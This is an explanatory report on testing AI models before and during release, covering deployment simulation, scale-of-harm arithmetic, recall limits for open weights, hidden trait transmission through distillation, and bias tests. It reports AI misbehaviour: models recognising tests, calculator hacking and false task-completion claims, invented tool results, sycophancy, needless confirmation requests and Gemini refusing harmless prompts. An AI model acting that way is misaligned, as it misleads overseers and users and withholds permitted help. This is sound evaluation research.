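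None of these experiments measured bias, but the same doubt applies to bias tests. A standard question about which of two people was forgetful looks much more like a test than a recruiter's request to rank 40 applicants does. A model could answer the test question carefully and still favour some names when ranking applicants.

Making tests more realistic should help, but testers need a way to check that they have succeeded. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that even indirect measures of evaluation awareness, such as a model's written reasoning, need data from real use to confirm that they work.

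### Replaying real conversations

In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the candidate model writes new replies in a random sample of real conversations that users had with the current model. An AI grader checks the replies for known faults, while an automated audit looks for new ones. OpenAI uses the share of replies with a given fault to forecast how often that fault will occur in real use. After release, it runs the same graders on the new model's actual conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

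The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of fault, including hate, self-harm, emotional reliance, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. Because the simulation used real prompts, it largely avoided the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

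The categories cover abusive content about protected groups but not unequal treatment of them. Each grader judges a single reply, so it can't detect whether a model that rejects one applicant would have accepted another with the same record and a different name. To find that kind of bias, OpenAI would have to replay each conversation twice, with a different name each time.

### How accurate the forecasts were

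The simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's difficult prompts on the nine categories that both methods covered. In 13 cases, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%), which is close to chance. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, for which no model had failed the test.

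Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the simulation's lead shrinks when smaller changes are included. The simulation was then right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts. Across all 20 categories, it predicted 84% of the larger changes correctly.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each fault would remain as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation came closer in eight of those.

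The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
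| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false statements about tools would triple, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed. But it underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. It also forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, but the real rate rose about two and a half times, an error that could matter more to users.

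To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again to messages from its own real conversations. The prompts and the model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, a problem they have since corrected. They estimate that a perfect simulation would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is encouraging, but OpenAI still has to show this accuracy on a new release.

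The GPT-5.4 results also don't fully test forecasting before release. OpenAI registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. By then the model had been released, though the team hadn't yet looked at the outcomes. The team couldn't have adjusted the new predictions to fit the results, but the predictions came too late to inform the decision to launch.

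The audit for new faults has succeeded once so far, when the researchers applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release and found calculator hacking. OpenAI could therefore have discovered this fault before launch. Because calculator hacking was fairly common, the result gives little indication of how well the audit would find rare faults.

The GPT‑4o update would have suited this method well, because it was a modest change to a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could have compared the old and new models' replies to the same messages. A person or an automated auditor would still have had to recognise the extra flattery as a fault. The simulation also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user's messages might change after a week of praise. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve OpenAI's estimates, but the company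 thinks doing so may matter in future.

### Why new kinds of product are harder

A developer can test an update to an existing chatbot by replaying past conversations, since last month's messages are a reasonable guide to next month's. But the first version of an image generator or an always-on agent has no past conversations to replay. The developer could use messages from an older product, but its users would rarely have asked for things it couldn't do. A chatbot without an image tool, for example, would receive few requests to undress someone in a photograph.

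Even within ChatGPT, the researchers left out conversations with attached files and those of business customers on the Enterprise plan. They also caution that their results don't show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities. The method therefore helps developers least when they launch a model they don't yet understand well. A staged release could supply the missing conversations, since the developer could replay the first users' messages before releasing the product to everyone else.

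Agents are also hard to test because they act on files, websites and other systems that change constantly. Letting an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. At first, a judge that saw a real session and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

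The coding simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories. By December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### What outside evaluators can do with public conversations

External evaluators can't usually see a developer's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users received free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to the release of their anonymised chats.

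Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of unwanted behaviour in those replies with the rates in real use. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and the range covering 95% of them ran from 11 times too low to 11 times too high. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking did appear at about the right rate, even though the conversations predated the model.

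The method is precise enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but often too rough to tell which of two similar models is safer. In the main OpenAI study, tests using WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the method is quick enough that an evaluator sending 60 prompts a minute could collect 100,000 replies well within a one-week testing window.

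Evaluators also need little access beyond the model itself. Developers rarely share a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell more for faults that depend on what the model knew, such as concealing its uncertainty.

WildChat's main weakness is that most of its chats are short. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have one or two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting. Few resemble an agent's work or a distressed person's long exchange with a chatbot. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six faults most closely connected with agents than for the others.

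Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies, which can't share their users' chats with one another. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four developers, and had GPT-5.4 judge them. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. GPT-5.4 may favour models made by OpenAI, its own developer. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

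Better public data would make outsiders less dependent on developers, but they would still need inside access to check a company's own tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

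## How fast a released model spreads and how fast it can be corrected

CTV News reports that OpenAI reached a billion active users less than four years after launching ChatGPT. But OpenAI can give all of them a new model in a day or two, so how many people a flawed model reaches depends mostly on the product that uses it. The product also limits how quickly the developer can correct the flaw.

### A changed default in an existing app

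When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT‑4o update in April 2025, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By September 2026 the company had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). Monthly counts include people who opened the app only once that month, so they aren't directly comparable with weekly counts.

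Many people use whichever model the app gives them. On 9 October 2026 Google removed two of its three Gemini models from free accounts, leaving only the smallest, Flash-Lite. Free users didn't have to install anything or agree to the change. Any fault specific to Flash-Lite would have reached far more people that day than the day before, although the model wasn't new.

The defaults of a few AI assistants determine most of the answers people see. Rijo cites Comscore figures showing that, of US prompts to seven assistants in June 2026, ChatGPT received 50% and Gemini 30%. Comscore didn't publish its sample sizes or margins of error. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A fault that appears only in a language with few users will produce fewer complaints, so the developer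 may take longer to notice it.

### A feature inside a social platform

When a social platform includes a model, people who came for something else can use it and publish what it makes. A bad answer in a private chat usually reaches one person, but thousands may see an output posted on a platform, and the person it harms may never have used the model. This happened on X around the start of 2026, when users had xAI's chatbot Grok make sexualised images of real people.

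The platform's owner can switch off such a feature quickly, but it must then find and delete the images users have already posted, and it can't delete copies on other sites.

Search engines also bring AI to people who didn't seek it out. Google plans to add agents to Search that can make bookings and purchases, according to Rijo. A faulty agent could cost a user money, whereas a bad link usually wastes a few seconds.

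### Access sold to other companies

Developers also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send prompts to the developer's servers. Google's API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute when ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users. By September, 2.5 million businesses were using OpenAI's products, according to 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

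These businesses offer the model under their own names, with their own system prompts and filters. A customer who gets a biased answer from a bank's assistant will probably complain to the bank, which may not recognise that the fault is in the model or report it to the developer. The developer may therefore learn of a fault later from API customers than from users of its own app.

### Downloadable weights

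Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of open-weight models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports Alibaba's own count of more than 3 billion downloads and more than 300,000 derivatives, which are models people made by altering one of Alibaba's. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August (王, 2026, *Alibabas Qwen wird zum weltweit meistheruntergeladenen offenen KI-Modell*), compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

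Download counts greatly overstate the number of users. According to baeke.info (2026), a digest of AI news, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that helps software search text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is about 7 million a day, and most presumably came from automated systems that fetch the same file repeatedly. Counting methods also differ. *The ATOM Report* (2026) put Qwen's total at almost a billion by March 2026. Rai describes Alibaba's figure of 3 billion as six months of downloads, while 王 treats it as the total to date. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal data with duplicates removed, because the public counts are less precise.

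Derivatives are a better sign that someone has built on a model. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, according to Constellation Research. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) reports more than 170,000 by the end of November. Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded, though. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 1.5% of them account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads each.

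Open-weight models usually spread more slowly than a changed default, but they stay in use longer. None of the 25 most downloaded models on Hugging Face dates from 2026, and 13 date from 2022. A fault in one of those 2022 models could still be affecting products four years later.

### What the House investigation found

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

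Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that cost at least $5,000 each to run. Anysphere had built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from China's Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

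Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with the Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. So the developers had no list of customers to warn if they found a fault, and outsiders couldn't estimate the models' use from sales figures. The chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, to make the models easier to trace.

The report is an argument against Chinese technology as well as an investigation. It compares the models to Huawei's network equipment. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises its warning that removing the models could take several years and cost taxpayers billions. The companies' evidence was more mixed. DoorDash thought it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Renamed American open-weight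 models are just as hard to trace.

### How many harmful outputs a fault produces

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the damage from a fault:

**harmful outputs = users × responses per user per day × failure rate × days until corrected**

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users who each receive an average of three responses a day over the week. That is 3.6 billion responses a day, and if one in a million is harmful, users receive 3,600 harmful responses a day. If the developer takes five days to correct the fault, about as long as OpenAI took with the GPT‑4o update, users receive 18,000 harmful responses in that time.

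| Failure rate | Corrected in 1 day | In 5 days | In 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 3,600 | 18,000 | 108,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 36,000 | 180,000 | 1.08 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 million | 18 million | 108 million |

A tester who sent 60 prompts a minute for five days would have about a 35% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million fault at least once. Four weeks of testing at that rate would raise the chance to 91%. If the fault still reached the public, correcting it in one day instead of five would prevent 14,400 of the 18,000 harmful responses.

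Some measured faults are much more common than one in a million. In OpenAI's study of real conversations, about 32 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies encouraged emotional reliance. At that rate, the chatbot in the example would give more than 1.1 million such replies a day.

The same calculation works for an API. Google's 32 billion tokens a minute come to about 46 trillion a day. If an average request uses 5,000 tokens, including the prompt, that is about 9.2 billion requests a day, and a one-in-a-million fault would affect 9,200 of them. But each business sees only its own share. Airbnb's assistant, with 80,000 exchanges a day, would show such a fault about once every 12 days, and thousands of businesses could each dismiss it as an isolated mistake.

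The formula assumes that everyone has the model for the whole period. For a gradual rollout, the developer has to calculate a total for each day and add up the daily totals. For a social platform, the developer should also multiply the result by the number of people who see each output.

The failure rate is also an average, so it may hide a concentrated risk. If a fault appears only in replies about self-harm, and one reply in 1,000 is about self-harm, an overall failure rate of one in a million means that one in 1,000 replies about self-harm is harmful. The total also doesn't reflect severity, so it would be the same for 18,000 clumsy stereotypes as for 18,000 replies encouraging self-harm.

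### How fine-tuning passes on a fault

Fine-tuning an existing model changes some of its behaviour and leaves much of the rest as it was. The Jamestown Foundation cites a China Media Project study of a Ugandan chatbot built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3 to work in a local language. The chatbot repeated the Chinese government's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Its makers presumably wanted to teach the model a language, and their training left its political slant in place.

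Many derivatives involve no new training. Their makers compress a model to run on a personal computer, or convert it for a particular chip. These copies usually keep most of the original's faults, so a team that builds on one should repeat the tests for bias and safety. But a small team may assume that the original developer has already tested the model enough.

### How a model's outputs pass on a fault

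Faults can also spread through training data. Developers often train one model, the student, on answers from another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, costs less than paying people to write examples. If the teacher's answers on some subject are slanted, the student learns the slant. A careful developer can look for slanted answers and remove them.

Cloud et al. (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that filtering a model's outputs may not stop its traits from passing to another model trained on them. They instructed a small OpenAI model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. Afterwards, it did so more than 60% of the time.

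In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. Cloud and colleagues again trained the student only on numbers from the teacher, and removed those with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions. The original model gave no such answers, and students of harmless teachers gave them less than 1% of the time.

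A short calculation helps to explain the result. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and training then shifts the teacher's by a small amount *δ*. The teacher's outputs change by about *Jδ*, where *J* is a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. If the student is trained to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is in the direction *JᵀJδ*. The dot product of that step and the teacher's shift is *δᵀJᵀJδ*, which equals |*Jδ*|² and can't be negative. The first step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, even if the outputs are only numbers.

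The calculation works only if both models start from the same parameters. In the experiments, the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Hidden transmission is therefore most likely between models in the same family, such as Qwen, or when a developer trains a new version on answers from an older one with the same base. Cloud and colleagues trained their students only on the teacher's outputs, so the effect may be weaker when a developer mixes those outputs with a lot of other material.

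Ordinary distillation can pass visible faults from one model to an unrelated one. The House report cites federal investigations that found Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce their abilities. Unless the developers filtered those answers carefully, they could have copied the models' biases too.

### Products that fail together

Suppose five employers use different software to screen job applications, and each program rejects 10% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a particular good applicant is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five programs run on one model and make identical mistakes, they all reject the same 10% of good applicants, even though each employer's error rate is unchanged.

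Real products fall between these extremes because they use different prompts, data and filters. But buyers can't easily judge how much two products have in common. An employer that changed suppliers after a complaint might get the same model under another name, just as a buyer of Composer 2 might have got Moonshot's model without knowing it.

The developer can also correct a shared model once for all five programs if they use it through an API. If each company has downloaded its own copy, the fault has to be repaired in all five copies.

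### What each correction can reach

A developer first has to notice the fault, whether through complaints, press reports or its own monitoring, in which an AI grader checks a sample of responses. In the chatbot example, checking one response in 1,000 means grading 3.6 million a day. A fault that occurs in one response per million would appear in that sample three or four times a day, and staff could easily overlook it among the grader's false alarms.

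Once it knows about a fault, the developer has several ways to correct it:

| Correction | In the developer's own app | Through an API | In downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Reaches all users within hours | No effect if customers write their own prompts | No effect unless the operator adopts it |
| Filter on the developer's servers | Covers every response | Covers all requests the developer sends through it | No effect |
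| Rollback | Took about a day for GPT‑4o | May miss customers who have chosen a fixed version | No effect |
| Withdrawal of a model or feature | Stops new outputs at once | Stops new outputs but may break customers' products | Stops downloads from the official page only |
| Retraining | Reaches all users, usually after weeks | Reaches customers when they change version | Reaches operators who replace their copy |

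**A new system prompt** is the quickest repair, but it may not be enough. The GPT‑4o update still needed a rollback.

**Filters** can block a known kind of output without changing the model. They work well for a fault that software can recognise, such as a naked image. They work less well for flattery or unequal treatment, because each response may look acceptable by itself. Filters can also block harmless responses. In the example, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless response in 1,000 would interrupt 3.6 million a day to stop 3,600 harmful ones.

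**Rollback** needs an earlier version without the fault, so it suits a bad update better than the first release of a new product. It also removes any improvements in the update. **Withdrawal** works even when no good version exists, but some of the harm falls on customers, who may have built a business on the model.

**Retraining** addresses the cause of a model's bad behavior. After restoring the old GPT‑4o, OpenAI planned to refine its core training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. The rollback gave it time to retrain without leaving the flattering version in use.

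These corrections affect only future outputs, not advice that a user has already followed or a rejection that an employer has already sent. A developer that keeps records can warn the people affected, but a job applicant may have no account with the developer and may not know that a model was involved.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are files of numbers. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer, make more copies and pass them on under another name. Those copies keep working even if the developer deletes the official page. A new licence can restrict later versions, but it doesn't disable copies people have already downloaded.

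The developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it doesn't know who most of the users are, and some will have reasons to stay with the old one. DoorDash's six-month estimate was for a company that knew which model it was using and had engineers to replace it. A small business that bought a product containing a renamed derivative of the model might never hear of the correction.

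Users can also remove a model's safeguards. The House report states that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing is enough to strip them from a powerful model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Releasing a version with stronger safeguards wouldn't stop someone who wanted the unsafe one.

Open weights also have safety advantages. Outsiders can inspect the model in ways that an API rarely allows, and a company can fix a fault without waiting for the developer. The developer also can't change a copy that someone has already downloaded, so a business running its own model in April 2025 could not be sent a bad update like GPT‑4o's. These benefits go mainly to users with the skill to test and maintain a model, while others may keep its faults for years.

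### The case for learning from use

Developers can't anticipate every fault, and some appear only when large numbers of people use a model for their own purposes. Releasing a model to 1% of the users in the chatbot example would produce 36 million responses to real requests a day, more than 400 times as many as a tester sending 60 prompts a minute. If the developer found a serious fault at this stage, the other 99% of users would not encounter it.

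Google followed this approach in October 2026 when it gave Gemini 4 Carbon, its strongest model, to a group of trusted cyber defenders first. The first users need to resemble the people who could be harmed, because cyber defenders can test how well a model finds security flaws but can tell the developer little about how it talks to a lonely teenager.

The size of the first group to receive a model also affects how much harm a fault does before the developer repairs it. Suppose one affected user in 100 complains, and the developer acts after 50 complaints. The model will then produce about 5,000 harmful outputs before the developer acts, however many people have it. If the fault affects one response in 1,000, a model released to 1% of users reaches that number in a little over three hours. If the repair takes another day, the total rises to about 41,000 harmful outputs, compared with about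 3.6 million if everyone had the model.

For a one-in-a-million fault, the same 1% release would take 139 days to produce 50 complaints. Few developers would wait that long, so most would probably discover the fault only after the full release. Staged release is most useful for catching common faults, and developers still need targeted tests for rare ones.

### The objection that users bear the risk

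When a developer relies on public use to find a model's faults, some people get hurt so that it can learn. Users of a chatbot rarely know that they are among the first to try a new version, and the company keeps most of the profit if that version succeeds. Other people, such as a woman whose photograph someone else uploads or an applicant whom a model ranks, have even less say because they haven't agreed to any terms of service.

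Delaying a release means that people wait longer for useful medical information or help with their work, and some faults would survive any amount of private testing. These are good reasons to release an imperfect model at some point, but weaker reasons to release it to everybody at once, because releasing it to a smaller group could provide much of the same information about its faults at lower risk.

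Users in an opt-in trial, such as OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, have agreed to take part. But these volunteers are likely to be more confident with technology than the average user, and their consent doesn't cover the other people their requests affect.

Whether the developer learns of a fault depends on how visible it is. If nobody recognises a biased ranking and complains, the developer in the staged-release example never reaches its 50 complaints and releases the biased model to everyone. To find this kind of fault, the developer has to run its own comparisons, which it can do before release without exposing anyone to the bias.

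Releasing a model and learning from its use is hardest to defend when the harm is irreversible or the developer can't withdraw the model. Developers of open-weight models can still release them in stages. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Developers can also offer a model through an API first and publish the weights once they have corrected the faults that early users find.

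Competition limits how long withholding a model can delay the spread of its abilities. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By September, according to the House report, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Defenders had about five months to use Mythos Preview to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

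## Launches with biased outputs, and how bias is tested

A single biased answer can look reasonable, so testers find most bias by comparing answers. When the difference is small, they need thousands of answers to detect it.

### Swapping one detail

The simplest test changes only one detail of a prompt. To check whether a model treats job applicants equally, testers write a set of applications and make two copies of each, one with a name common among white Americans and the other with a name common among Black Americans. They ask the model whether to interview each applicant, then compare how often it says yes for each group. Testers can also state the group outright, by describing one applicant as Muslim and the other as Christian.

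Stating a person's group outright makes the purpose of the test obvious, so a model trained to avoid offence may show less bias in the test than in ordinary use. Using a name to indicate the group is more realistic, but names also suggest age and social class. Testers need several names for each group, or one unusual name could decide the result.

Either way, the result applies only to the task they chose. A model that ranks applications fairly might still write warmer references for men, or infer a person's background from clues that nobody thought to swap. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues, who found that language models represent a user's gender and education internally, and that altering this representation substantially changed the models' answers.

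### Questions with a known answer

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions from New York University. Each scenario comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct choice is "unknown". The question in Anthropic's system card about which book-club organiser was forgetful is an example. In the other version, an extra sentence gives the answer, for instance by saying that the 22-year-old forgot the date. If a model still picks the 78-year-old, its answer reflects a stereotype rather than the evidence in the text.

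To calculate a bias score, testers set aside the "unknown" answers, take the share of the rest that fit the stereotype, double it and subtract 1. The score is 1 if all of those answers fit the stereotype, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. For ambiguous questions, they then multiply by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 ambiguous questions correctly, and 40 of its 50 mistakes fit the stereotype. Its score is 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, which looks nearly unbiased even though four out of five mistakes fit the stereotype.

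Testers can run the bias benchmark BBQ in hours without a grader, so it suits a short testing window. But its questions are in English, concern stereotypes common in the United States and resemble exam questions. The format can also change a model's answers. When Ozerov's team at Vals AI, a company that tests models, forced yes-or-no answers to political questions, the results sometimes changed substantially. The models also reasoned much more often about which response the tester expected.

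### Paired political prompts

Many political questions have no agreed answer, so testers ask a model to do the same task for opposing sides. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, testers ask in one prompt why the Affordable Care Act strengthens American healthcare and in another why it weakens it. A model that writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other isn't even-handed.

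Anthropic has reported political-bias results for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, and it published its paired-prompt method that November. According to Stephen's Lighthouse, the test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that the test scores whether the model treats both requests in a pair equally, how well it deals with opposing views and how often it refuses.

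The grader is itself a model, and its judgement affects the result. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models under test. As a check, the company had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a subsample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that accepts such answers won't detect bias in a model that writes the requested essay for one side but evades the request for the other.

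According to Plushcap, Anthropic acknowledged that the test concentrates on US politics and uses single exchanges. Another limit is that the score averages over many topics, so a model that failed all of the roughly nine pairs on one topic would lose only 0.7 percentage points overall. A model could also pass without being accurate, by arguing equally well for and against an established fact.

| Test | What testers vary | What they score | What they can miss |
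|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped names or labels | One detail about a person | Differences in decisions, ratings or tone | Other tasks, and clues besides the name |
| BBQ | Whether the text contains the answer | Mistakes, and the share that fit a stereotype | Open-ended writing, stereotypes from other countries |
| Paired political prompts | The side the user wants argued | Equal effort, opposing views, refusals | Accuracy, politics outside the United States, long conversations |

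All three normally use text. They don't cover an image generator's pictures, or a hiring product that takes only a number from the model and makes the decision outside it.

### How many prompts a comparison takes

Suppose a model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from one group and 12% from another. Testers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of prompts they need in each group is approximately:

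***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

The first factor comes from the two error rates and equals about 7.85. The expression in square brackets is 0.1956 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so *n* is about 3,840. With only 100 prompts per group, the tester would detect the difference about 7% of the time, only slightly more often than they would get a false alarm if there were no difference. For a gap half as wide, 10% against 11%, *n* is nearly four times as large.

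Matched pairs can reduce the number of applications needed. If testers submit each application under both names, they can ignore the pairs in which the model's decision stays the same. Suppose the name changes the decision in 4% of pairs, with 3% going against the second group and 1% against the first. The gap is still two percentage points, but about 780 pairs are enough to detect it. This advantage disappears if the model often gives different decisions on identical applications.

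At 60 prompts a minute, comparing two groups with 3,840 prompts each takes a little over two hours. Testers who want to cover four groups, five languages and ten tasks have 200 combinations to test, which takes 768,000 prompts, or about nine days at the same speed.

They also produce 300 comparisons between pairs of groups, and a perfectly fair model would fail about 15 of them by chance. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, testers can divide the 5% threshold by 300. Each combination then needs about 10,400 prompts, and the whole test takes 24 days. A developer with plenty of computing power could finish much sooner, but an external evaluator with a capped connection and one week would have to leave out most of the combinations.

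Some launches have failed so visibly that nobody needed samples of this size.

### Gemini's images of people, February 2024

At the start of February 2024, Google gave its Gemini app an image generator that could draw people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that within three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that the tool apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on Thursday 22 February, the date implied by Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

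Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation the next day. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people because it has users around the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts where a range made no sense, such as those set in a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts that it treated as sensitive.

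Google overcorrected. It tried to avoid pictures that show only one kind of person, but introduced a different bias. A bias test that only counted the variety of people in each picture would have given these faulty pictures a good score.

Google had tuned the tool to avoid violent images, sexual images and pictures of real people, but Raghavan doesn't describe how the company tested it for bias before launch. Changing only the race named in a prompt would have been enough to find the refusals. For example, a tester could have compared "a white veterinarian with a dog", which Raghavan says the tool should follow, with the same request for a Black veterinarian. Even if the tool had refused only half of such prompts, trying five would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem. Testing a short list of historical scenes would have revealed the inaccurate images of Vikings.

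More time would therefore have helped only if Google had used it to write different prompts. Michigan Public (2024) reports that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias" and promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

### Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025

Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that in early July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". Grok answers users publicly on X, so anyone on the platform could see the posts. xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior many experienced".

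xAI traced the posts to a change in the software and instructions around the model. The change had been active for about 16 hours. Old code had made Grok echo other users' posts, including extremist ones, and its instructions had also told it not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI removed the code and said the underlying language model hadn't caused the posts.

On that account, the antisemitism was an unintended result of xAI's choice to let its chatbot offend people. The company had little control over whose opinions the chatbot would pick up, and it published no bias test of the new instructions.

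Another month of testing the language model alone would probably have missed the fault, since xAI located it outside the model. Testers needed to run the complete product on real threads from X, including hostile ones, and check what it posted, which they could have done in an afternoon. But a developer can change a system prompt in minutes and may not consider the change a launch, much as OpenAI had considered its GPT‑4o update too subtle to announce.

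### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same month. People soon noticed that it searched for the views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering political questions, including some about Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But since it knew that xAI had made it, it looked up what the company or Musk had said, so as to match them. xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording.

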